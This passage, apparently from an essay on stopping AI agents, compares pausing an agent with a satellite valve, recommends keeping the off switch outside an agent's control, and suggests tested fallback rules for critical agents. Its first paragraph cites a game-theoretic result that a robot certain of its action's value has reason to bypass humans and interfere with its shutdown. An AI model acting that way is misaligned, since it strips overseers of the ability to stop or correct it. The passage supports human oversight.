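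An agent with enough access could also interfere with the means of stopping it, whereas the valve on a satellite cannot stop a command from reaching it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include this option in their game and show that a robot completely certain of an action's value has a reason to bypass any person who might make a mistake. Operators should therefore keep an agent's off switch outside the systems that the agent can control.

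The comparison overstates the harm of stopping. A paused spacecraft still uses power, drifts and may overheat, but a paused program can usually wait until the next check with no further damage. In the valve example, this would make *h*, the chance of disaster before the next contact, close to zero, and waiting would nearly always be better than acting on weak evidence. This applies only if the agent actually stops, because leaving it running while somebody investigates is closer to leaving the valve untreated.

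Some agents do work that cannot wait. If one is blocking attacks on a hospital's network, pausing it removes the protection until somebody takes over. Its operators need a simpler replacement ready, perhaps a fixed set of blocking rules, and should test the replacement before they rely on pausing the agent.
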